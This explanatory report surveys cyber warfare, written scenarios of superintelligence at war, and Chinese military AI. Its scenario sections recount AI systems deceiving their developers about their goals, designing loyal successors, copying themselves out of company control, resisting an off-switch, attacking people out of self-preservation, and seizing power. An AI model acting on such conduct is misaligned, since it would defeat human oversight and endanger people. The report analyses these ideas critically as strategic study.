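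The case of QTFY looks more like ordinary spying. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, which it said QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had created and run from a company in Nanjing. Its first statement listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims. Two days later, Vicens and Satter (2026) reported in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* that the department had corrected this to say QTFY had targeted all the agencies on the list but compromised only some. An FBI affidavit described break-ins at three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and several other organisations. The attempt on NASA had failed because the agency had already fixed the software the group tried to exploit.

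Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the American announcement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, also quotes him accusing Washington of its own pre-positioning at China's National Time Service Center.

China had first made that charge in October 2025. The centre keeps the country's standard time, which telephone networks, banks, power grids and the armed forces all use. The Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022 and then used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's networks. According to *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using 'special cyberattack weapons'* (Associated Press, 2025), the ministry said only that the NSA had "attempted" to enter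 a key timing system. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) lists the consequences the ministry feared, from power cuts to failed space launches.

The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the US embassy did not address it either and spoke about Chinese hacking instead. Chinese government specialists published a technical analysis, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that neither China's allies nor private researchers had backed the claim. The American findings on Volt Typhoon are better corroborated, because allied governments and several companies have supported them. Still, the Chinese charge is plausible. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a plan, Nitro Zeus, to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if nuclear diplomacy failed and war followed.

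### Whether cyber attack can decide a war

Predictions of decisive cyber war are older than any of these attacks. In 1993 two analysts at the RAND Corporation, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, expected information to matter more in future wars than mass or mobility. Later writers warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack that would cripple a country through its computers. They pointed out that signals cross the world in an instant, one flaw can exist in millions of machines, and an attacker can hide.

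Others expect cyber operations to change the balance of power without a war. Kello (2013), in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, argues that cyber weapons endanger strategic stability by creating new kinds of harm between peace and war. Richard Harknett and Max Smeets similarly argue that a long campaign of thefts and disruptions might shift power between states even if no single operation does.

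Thomas Rid set out the opposing case in his book *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013). He defined an act of war as one that is violent, serves a purpose and has a political aim, and he found no cyber attack that met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as espionage, sabotage or subversion. Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most cyber damage is temporary, so an attacker gains little unless it also has an army ready to exploit the confusion.

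Lindsay used Stuxnet to argue that cyber weapons slightly strengthen states that are already strong. He wrote that such attacks are difficult to prepare and are most attractive when deterrence is working, because the attacker can then expect the victim not to respond with open war. He and Kello debated the point in *A Cyber Disagreement*.

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer gives the most developed explanation for the modest results. He compares hacking to the work of undercover agents, because both depend on secretly exploiting weaknesses in someone else's system. An attacker has to learn how the system works and avoid discovery, which limits an operation's speed (the time from start to effect), intensity (how many targets it harms and how badly), and control (over the system and the consequences). More of one usually means less of the others. Stuxnet had fairly precise effects but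 took years, while NotPetya was quick and enormously destructive but escaped control.

Maschmeyer tested the idea on five disruptive Russian operations in Ukraine, where a leading cyber power faced a much weaker opponent and should have done well. He concluded that they had little strategic value. Healey (2022) objected that this assessment ignored several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The Viasat attack came after his original study and fits the theory less well, because it was widespread and arrived exactly on time, although its military value was still limited.

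The evidence so far favours the sceptics, because no cyber attack has decided a war. But no major power has yet used its hidden access against another in a full-scale war, so past attacks are weak evidence about that case. Power cuts lasting a few hours did not change Ukrainian policy, but a few days of confusion at Pacific ports and airfields might matter much more if China were trying to take Taiwan before American forces arrived.

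### How much depends on scarce experts

Some of the slowness comes from a shortage of skilled people. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, Neslony (2026) draws on more than 20 years in American cyber operations. US Cyber Command's main force has about 6,200 people, he writes, but only dozens can both build tools and adapt them during an operation. The others rely on ready-made tools, and their work stalls when a target differs from what they expected. Neslony blames Maschmeyer's trade-off on this way of organising the force and thinks it would disappear if AI agents could spread the skills of the best operators. Nobody has tested this at scale, however, and he still says attacks on hardened targets take months or years.

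AI could plausibly reduce the labour needed to study a network, find its weaknesses and write tools for it, and agents have already done much of this in some recent intrusions. Simple scanning already needs few people. QTFY's scanning platform handled more than two million tasks on one day in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. AI would make a larger difference to the skilled work that follows. If 50 experts work in pairs and each pair needs a year per target, they can prepare 25 targets a year. If agents did nine-tenths of the work, the same people could prepare 250.

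More intrusions also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of finding each hidden foothold in any month, and that the chances are independent. An attacker with 25 footholds has about a 5% chance of keeping them all secret for a year, and one with 250 has almost no chance. One discovery can expose the others if they share tools. AI agents might avoid this by making every intrusion different, but defenders can use AI as well. The Chinese security company 360 told Global Times that it already uses AI agents to find signs of an attack in large amounts of data.

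Control is harder to assess. A better understanding of the target might have prevented the errors in the 2016 grid attack and helped the GRU foresee how far NotPetya would spread. It would have made no difference to NotPetya if the officers already knew the risk and accepted it. Attackers also can't learn everything from data. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on real centrifuges, and faster programming would not have removed the need to obtain and run them.

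More expert labour also doesn't prevent the victim from recovering. Ukrainian engineers could still have closed their switches by hand if an AI had opened them. An attacker able to run many more operations could have struck again the next day and the day after, which might have exhausted the repair crews. Even so, Russia would still have needed troops able to take and hold ground to take advantage of the disruption.

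Commanders also wait for permission. Neslony complains that distant senior officials have to approve almost every significant action, and he wants governments to let operators act within limits agreed in advance. AI agents would shorten preparation, so waiting for approval would take up a larger share of the total time. A government that removed this delay would act faster, but its leaders would have fewer chances to stop an attack that might spread like NotPetya.

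## Written scenarios of superintelligence at war, 1965 to 2026

No government has had enough expert hackers to find out what a very large cyber campaign could achieve. Writers on superintelligence imagine a machine that would end the shortage of hackers, weapons designers, planners and propagandists. Nobody has used such a machine in a war, so these writers argue from history or from assumptions about how fast AI would improve, or they tell a story. Their critics mostly ask how the machine's ideas would become weapons and what rivals would do in the meantime.

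### Good's machine and Bostrom's decisive advantage

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing, described a machine that would far surpass people in every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Because it would also be better at designing machines, it could start what Good called an intelligence explosion. The paper is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain and hardly mentions war, but its first sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to the writer James Barrat, Good noted in 1998 that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

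Nick Bostrom turned Good's idea into an argument about power in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that would matter in a struggle for control:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategising, meaning long-term planning against intelligent opponents
- social manipulation, such as persuading officials or recruiting helpers
- hacking
- technology research, including weapons
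- economic productivity, which pays for the rest

A system that had only some of these could use them to get the others. A system good at hacking, for example, could steal money and computing power and use both for research.

Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the speed of the "take-off", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a take-off fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and slow if it lasted decades or longer. Competing projects are usually months or years apart. The first Soviet atomic test, for instance, came 49 months after the first American one. If the take-off is shorter than the gap between the two leading projects, the leader reaches superintelligence before the second project's take-off begins, and can then use its new abilities to keep the second project from catching up.

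Suppose two projects are six months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Nobody knows how to convert these ratios into military strength, but the comparison shows why a lead that means little in ordinary times could become enormous in a fast take-off.

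The American atomic monopoly is a useful test of the next step, from a technical lead to domination. The United States alone had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly did not prevent this, partly because the Americans then had only a few dozen bombs and partly because their leaders did not want to start a new war. Bostrom thought that caution, internal disputes and uncertainty might likewise keep a human government from using a decisive advantage, but that a machine with a single goal might have no such restraint.

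Spies also shortened the monopoly, since the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the American design. Theft would matter less in a take-off lasting days, because the stolen model would be out of date before the thief could use it. In a take-off lasting two years, theft might wipe out most of the lead. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a fast take-off, which he gave reasons to think likely but could not show would happen.

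Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether an AI would choose to improve itself. He points out that people fear more capable AI because it might not share their goals, and that an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine improves itself on its own initiative. It applies less to a war between states, where a government could order the improvement whatever the machine preferred.

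### Weapons as a goal of the machine

Bostrom treated weapons as one of many things a superintelligence might build. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that almost any advanced AI would seek them. A rival AI or a hostile state could obstruct whatever goal it had, so it would have reason to prepare for a fight or at least to strengthen its bargaining position. They call this a "militarization drive" and think it could affect even a benevolent system. In the worst cases they describe, an AI uses nuclear weapons against its rivals, threatens a global catastrophe as blackmail, or fights another AI while people suffer the consequences.

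They think the strength of the drive depends on how fast the AI takes off and how many potential rivals it has. They also expect the drive to merge with national defence. Armed forces would help a system grow quickly, but a superintelligence built for defence would have distorted values. The merger would make it harder to tell whether a government was arming its AI or the AI was arming itself, because officials would approve each new weapon for their own reasons.

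The argument's weak point is the step from "weapons would be useful" to "the AI would seek them". Weapons are useful to most states, but many keep small armies because large ones would cost too much or alarm the neighbours. An AI that acquired weapons would likewise risk being shut down if people noticed. The argument depends on the assumption that the AI's goals are important enough to justify that risk.

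### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an online essay that compared the effect of superintelligence with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had spent months digging in. The American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer, but won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

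Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He concluded that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was. His figures are at least consistent, since at ten times the normal pace, two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

His casualty figures are broadly right, although about half of the 292 died in accidents and other incidents outside combat. But technology only partly explains the result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied the battles in the 1990s, pointed out that US Marines in 1960s-design tanks also suffered very light losses. Iraqi troops had built poor defensive positions and often failed to post guards who could warn of an attack. Biddle concluded that the new weapons made these mistakes very damaging, but that a more skilled army with Iraq's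 equipment would have done much better.

The coalition also had time and factories. It spent more than five months moving troops and supplies to the Gulf, then bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days before the ground attack. The American M1 tank had entered service in 1980 and the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1983, after years of development. If the United States had gone to war in 1976 with the same ideas still on paper, it would have had neither the tank nor the aircraft.

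Aschenbrenner answered that robots would do the building, and he imagined factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But he called a lead of one to three years decisive, while allowing up to a decade for this industrial growth to leave rivals far behind. A country two years ahead might therefore have excellent designs but relatively few finished weapons. He also suggested that a lead of months could be enough, using hacking to shut down armed forces, smaller drone swarms to threaten a country's leaders, or new biological weapons. These would need less industry, but the Gulf War is not evidence for any of them.

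Iraq had no nuclear weapons, either. Aschenbrenner thought a superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces as well, a claim that many specialists reject.

His comparison also requires the lead to last. Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms or model weights from American laboratories, and that China could then start its own intelligence explosion. He saw this as a reason to guard the laboratories better, but it is equally a reason to doubt that either country would keep a two-year lead. Rendall and colleagues add that he seemed to assume China would not go to war while the United States built its superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into a safety agreement, or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They also warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

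### RAND's five problems

In his testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to consider a less dramatic possibility, that a laboratory could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people in the field. Mitre works at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, and his testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd.

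One possibility is that AI might suddenly provide a decisive "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyber attack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. Even then, the victim would still have its missiles and aircraft. Another possibility is a broader shift in power as armed forces adopt AI. It might become easier to find hidden forces, or large numbers of cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones. Mitre notes that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. Britain was the first to use tanks, in 1916, but Germany used them to much greater effect in 1940. By the same logic, a country could build the first superintelligence and lose its advantage to one that reorganised its army faster.

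The third problem is that people without expert training might learn from AI how to make dangerous weapons. The fourth is that AI systems might become independent actors outside human control. The fifth is instability during the race. A government might strike or build up its forces because it believes a rival is close to a breakthrough, even if the rival isn't.

The political scientist James Fearon replied to this list in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He thought the first two problems too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an early attack. Much of the discussion reminded him of Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone proposes a defence, such as disconnecting a nuclear command system from the internet, and someone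 else replies that a superintelligence would get round it by brainwashing the officers. If the machine can do anything physics allows, no policy can help, and trusting even one's own government with it would make little sense.

Fearon focused on what a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses between several routes of attack by tossing a coin in private, the machine can't work out the route before the order goes out. It also can't reliably predict whether two countries will be at war in three years, because too many small events affect the outcome and it lacks most of the information. Simulations might help, but no one could test a forecast about a kind of war that has never happened.

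His most practical objection is that even if the machine invents a brilliant drone swarm, people still have to set up factories, train units and make thousands of small decisions. Those people want different things and hide information from each other. This is a serious obstacle while people run the factories and armies. It would shrink if AI managers and robots took over most of the work, but the leading country would have to build those robots first.

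Fearon worried more about individuals and small groups. He expected AI to make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and to spread so much distrust that societies could no longer act together. He said he had no considered view on the fourth problem, AI as an independent actor. He also doubted that anyone could usefully define something we can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it gives planners no way to tell which of these threats to prepare for.

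### AI 2027, step by step

*AI 2027* is an attempt to supply the missing details. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might reach superintelligence.

In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. That summer China's leaders decide they are falling behind and bring the country's AI researchers together in one protected zone. By January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, has tripled OpenBrain's pace. In February Chinese spies steal its weights. The American president orders cyber attacks on the Chinese project in retaliation, but they do little harm because China has cut its most important computers off from outside networks. Both countries move forces closer to Taiwan.

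OpenBrain then builds models that program better than any person and, by September, do better research too. Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 work at 50 times human speed and make a year's progress in algorithms every week. OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving it about its goals. In October somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee of company executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is only a few months behind.

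AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee keeps using Agent-4, the AI designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of American officials. Each government gives its AI robots, factories and weapons because it fears the other. The American and Chinese systems then arrange a peace agreement that serves their own interests. In 2030, once robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning. The United States keeps its lead, and its superintelligence reaches a deal with the Chinese one, but a small group of Americans ends up with extraordinary power.

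The two countries never fight a major war in either ending of *AI 2027*. They steal from, sabotage and threaten each other, but the violence in the worse ending comes from an AI system that both sides have armed. The scenario is most useful for showing one way an AI system without an army could get one. At each step, fear of the rival gives officials a reason to hand over more control.

The weakest part of AI 2027 was its timetable. A physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecasting model in June 2025. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of task an AI could do would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the infinite series takes 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The curve reaches infinity in under four years whatever the starting task length, so this version comes close to assuming an explosion in AI capability rather than predicting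 it. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised their model. They had described 2027 as a plausible year, not a certain one.

Events since then have not disproved the story's early steps. METR found that test scores at Anthropic were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is not far from the story's speed-ups for 2026, although the two measures differ. The story's progress in factories is harder to believe. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941, with wartime money and powers behind it, but did not reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944. An AI might plan such a plant better, but it would still have to wait for concrete, machine tools and electricity. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a sequel to *AI 2027* from the same group, was published in July 2026. Rendall and colleagues list it among the proposals to restrict or halt such development internationally.

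### Wars that people lose or cannot see

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, whenever that happens, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a superintelligence would probably end up with strange goals, and that people would be in its way.

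The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its company's control, earns and steals money, and works through people who don't know whom they are helping. It eventually uses a disease to make humanity dependent on its help. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would go this way. They compare the situation to playing a chess program far stronger than you, where you can be confident that you will lose without being able to predict the moves.

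The comparison is persuasive about planning but leaves out much of war. A chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent and knows where they all are, whereas a new superintelligence would start with incomplete information and no factories or soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it could get what it needs through the internet and human helpers, and criminals already do this on a small scale. Their certainty that everyone will die is harder to defend. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also report that 40% of AI researchers in that year's expert survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. That is considerable concern, but well short of a consensus that everyone will die. In an interview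 with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares discussed his proposal that the United States, China and other countries stop the technology together.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), a Marine Corps University article, imagines a war between two superhuman AI systems. The United States and China each have one by 2027, under a rule that it must not harm people. On 27 May 2030 the American system takes full control of national defence. Within 12 hours the Chinese system concludes that an attack is almost certain and strikes. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving people with roughly seventeenth-century tools. Zweibelson calls this a "phantasmal war" because people could not see or understand the fighting.

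The opening is plausible, since handing all defences to a machine would look like preparation for war. The rule against harming people makes less sense. Fewer than a billion people lived in the seventeenth century, and farming with the tools of that time could not feed today's eight billion. Any system clever enough to fight this war would predict that its actions would kill most of humanity.

### Seven kinds of war

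These writers describe several kinds of war that would develop at different speeds. The technology needed for the cyber attacks they describe may be close. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* reports Dubber and Lazar's (2025) argument that autonomous cyber operations are the most urgent military danger and do not require superintelligence. The AI agents carrying out these operations could copy themselves across many computers, which makes them harder to destroy than a physical weapon.

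Drones might also become much more dangerous without much change to the aircraft. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who writes about military technology, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the real change would be in command and control. Armies divide people into squads, companies and battalions, whereas a swarm could attack from several directions at once, repair its own communications network and respond to the enemy faster than human units could coordinate.

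The table sets out how each kind of war would work, what would slow it down, and what already exists.

| Kind of war | How it would work | What would slow it down | Nearest thing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Agents enter thousands of networks and disable them together | Isolated systems, manual controls and repair crews | OpenAI's test agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
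| Mass-produced drones and robots | Swarms coordinate their own attacks, and factories quickly replace losses | Supplies of motors, batteries and explosives, and enemy jamming | Russia and Ukraine making millions of small drones a year, most of them with human pilots |
| Faster command and planning | AI combines reports from all sensors and redirects forces within minutes | Commanders' approval, false data, and the speed of ships and lorries | Project Maven, which helps analysts to find targets |
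| New weapons, including biological ones | AI does decades of research in a few years | Experiments, materials, skilled laboratory work and testing | AI that predicts the shapes of proteins for medical research |
| Political subversion | AI persuades, deceives or blackmails large numbers of people, including officials | Public distrust, competing messages and uncertain results | State influence campaigns that use AI-written posts and faked videos |
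| Industrial out-production | Robots build factories that make more robots and weapons | Mines, power stations, machine tools and construction time | Fanuc's factories in Japan, where robots help to build robots |
| Coercion without fighting | The leading state shows that it could win and demands concessions | The rival's disbelief and its nuclear weapons | American limits on the export of advanced AI chips |

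Cyber attack, planning and subversion need the least new construction, so a state with a sudden lead would probably turn to them first. Their results are also the hardest to predict. Drones and industrial production have more reliable effects but take longer, which gives a rival time to copy them or respond.

To coerce a rival by threat, the leading state has to show what its system can do. But if it demonstrates a way into the rival's power grid, the rival's engineers can close it, and if it demonstrates nothing, the rival may think it is bluffing. Nuclear weapons did not have this problem, because a country that watched a test still had no defence against the bomb.

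### War for a state and war by the machine

The same cyber attack could be part of a war between governments or a war between people and an AI, and the two wars would end differently. A government can order a ceasefire and usually wants something from the enemy, such as territory or a change of policy. If an AI were acting for itself, its opponents might have no government to negotiate with, and the AI might have no obvious reason to stop.

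Even so, conflicting goals do not have to lead to war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's model of war between states. Suppose two sides dispute some resources, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20% of the resources. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original total, from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war.

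Goldstein argues that such deals could easily fail between people and AI, partly because the two sides might disagree about who would win. If both think they have a 70% chance, each expects to get 56% of the total from war, and no division can give both of them that much. Test scores do not show how an AI would do in a war, and nobody has fought such a war. People might also be overconfident, since someone who believes that AI will always obey sees no reason to offer it anything.

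A change in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree about the odds of winning. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only 10% next year, each year's resources are worth 1, and war destroys 20% of them. If people fight now, the winner keeps what is left for both years, so they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they wait, they can have at most 1 this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war, so it would leave them no more than 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28, and people do better by attacking now. The AI could work this out too and strike first. A binding promise from the AI not to use its future power would solve the problem, but nobody could enforce it.

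Some deals would make this worse. If an AI agreed to keep an off-switch, it would become weaker and less able to insist on the rest of the agreement. People would likewise weaken their own position if they let the AI improve itself a little.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. During the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other but did not attack each other's territory. Borders and coastlines gave them obvious limits to observe, and both had cities and civilians to protect. An AI might have no borders, cities or civilians. He suggests giving AI systems territory, or even citizenship, so that they have more in common with people and more to lose. This might make agreements easier, but it would also give resources to a possible enemy.

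Goldstein describes AI systems that start without a state and pool money, form large companies or set up their own protection forces. He also considers a revolt inside a weak country that could end with an AI government. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most writers have neglected the simplest motive, self-preservation. An AI might decide that people threaten its existence and attack them deliberately, whereas these writers worry that it will harm people while carrying out a badly worded task.

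Goldstein's model covers only AI with roughly human-level power. A vastly stronger system would have no need to bargain with people. An AI still gaining that power would depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make new chips. If it killed them before robots could replace them, it would soon stop working, so for some years even a hostile AI would have a strong reason to keep the peace, or at least to appear peaceful.

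## Chinese and Russian military AI, 2017 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American model, and Russia hardly appears. In reality, both countries' armed forces have worked for about a decade on much simpler systems, such as software that tracks ships or keeps a drone pointed at a tank. Their leaders have said publicly what they want from AI, but outsiders rely on tenders, wrecked drones, and the records of American AI companies whose products Chinese and Russian engineers have used to learn what they have obtained.

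### China's 2017 plan and intelligentised warfare

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep up with the leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan was about industry and research, but it also called for AI to give "strong support to command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment", in the translation quoted in *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). "Military deduction" is a literal translation of a Chinese term for wargaming.

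China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave them tanks, ships and aircraft, "informatisation" connects these through networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. The PLA calls war in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and fighting "intelligentised warfare". Suppose China is looking for an American aircraft carrier. A mechanised navy sends a patrol plane, whose crew reports by radio. An informatised navy collects reports from planes, ships and satellites on a shared network, where officers piece them together. In an intelligentised navy, software would combine the reports, predict where the carrier will be in an hour, and suggest which missiles to fire.

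PLA interest in AI grew after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. That year Chen Hanghui, a Chinese military academic, predicted that war would become too fast for the human brain and that commanders would have to hand most decisions to machines. Official statements have been more cautious. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote only that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up work on unmanned and intelligent forces.

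PLA planners want to use the extra speed for what they call system destruction warfare. They would paralyse a fleet by striking its sensors, communications and command posts rather than sinking every ship. A newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, adds AI to help find those weak points. Neither concept requires a superintelligence, but both require good data, secure networks and officers who know when to trust the software, which an army may still lack long after it has written the doctrine.

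### What the PLA has tried to buy

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some requests were for language models. One buyer wanted a model to search the internet for material on people or groups the PLA might try to influence, and another wanted one to spot early signs of an epidemic. Some buyers asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023.

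Much of the demand was for decision support, meaning software that gathers information and suggests what a commander might do. The PLA wanted systems that would forecast social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One buyer asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted help recognising submarines by their sound, which would reduce one of the US Navy's main advantages. One request was for a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body and had a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages.

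The PLA may want decision support more than other armed forces do because it has less confidence in its officers. For about a decade Chinese military newspapers have complained of commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises, failings known as the "five incapables". Software might help with some of these, but it might also hide them, since an officer who can't judge a situation is less able to notice when the software's assessment is wrong.

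These requests are evidence of what the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether bidders had delivered anything that worked. They did not see classified purchases, and they found no requests for major weapons. Most of the contracts were small, and many had to be finished within three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes. Their definition of AI also included data collection and hardware that might later run AI. One request, for base security, listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

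Contract awards are better evidence because they show that the PLA at least chose a supplier. In 2025 CSET published a study of 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. State-owned defence groups still led, but hundreds of civilian companies and universities also took part, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's growing civilian-defence AI ties will challenge US, report says*. A drone maker in Chengdu sold the PLA a complete combat system, and a leading Beijing university took on work to improve coordination between drones.

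In wartime, China could go further and requisition what it needs. A revised mobilisation law came into force on 1 October 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* suggests that the government could use the law to draw on civilian AI and drone companies, possibly before a war begins.

### Drone swarms and exercises

China has built combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. It prominently displayed them, along with unmanned ground vehicles and underwater drones, at its military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It is less clear how much these machines can do without people. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) traces Chinese military patents on swarms back to 2009. By 2021 the PLA saw swarms as an area in which it might overtake the United States. It has since tested several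 swarm systems that, in ISW's words, "claim to use AI".

The most recent American survey is the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). *The Chinese Army and American Nvidia Chips* (2026), by Syria's state news agency SANA, lists some of its findings. PLA exercises in 2026 included crews working with unmanned systems, AI that recognised targets and divided them among weapons, and decision support for commanders. China also displayed an AI-assisted drone swarm called Atlas and the Jiutian, a large drone that can release and coordinate smaller ones. Exercises are stronger evidence than parades, but their organisers usually know where the targets are and can decide how much jamming to allow.

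China would most likely use such systems in a war over Taiwan. The Diplomat's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal swarms that would fight in cities with little human supervision. The Department of Defense's latest report on Chinese military power, the *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) summarises its theme as simultaneous disruption and progress. Xi has purged many senior officers and defence executives, yet the Pentagon thinks the PLA is still moving towards the capabilities he wants it to have by 2027 for a war over Taiwan.

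### Chinese engineers and Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an unusually close view of how some Chinese weapons engineers work. It describes accounts that the company had closed because their users were applying Claude to weapons, spying or fraud.

One user in China built a program with about 16 modules for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences, and produced 12 versions of it. The program calculated how far an opponent's radars could see, estimated how well jamming would work against them, ranked the targets, and assigned jamming aircraft over a campaign of several days. It also modelled the reach of American-made Patriot and THAAD air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, missile batteries and major air bases.

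Anthropic judged this person to be a researcher in China's defence industry. Account data and flagged content indicated links to Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. These links don't show that the PLA ordered the software or has used it. The user connected the software to another AI model on an internal network, so closing the Claude account may not have ended the work.

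Another user drafted a specification for a system to intercept torpedoes and a proposal of more than 200 pages. The user had Claude play a hostile reviewer, then revised the proposal to meet its criticisms. Anthropic thought the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer that hoped to sell to the navy, but it could not attribute the work to a particular company or person. In a third case, someone who claimed to lead a three-person team used Claude to study foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and to write briefings for senior officials.

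Anthropic was more confident about which companies had copied Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is normal when the owner agrees. Anthropic attributed unauthorised distillation to specific Chinese laboratories with "high confidence", and said Alibaba's campaign was the largest it had measured. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba's operators added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models.

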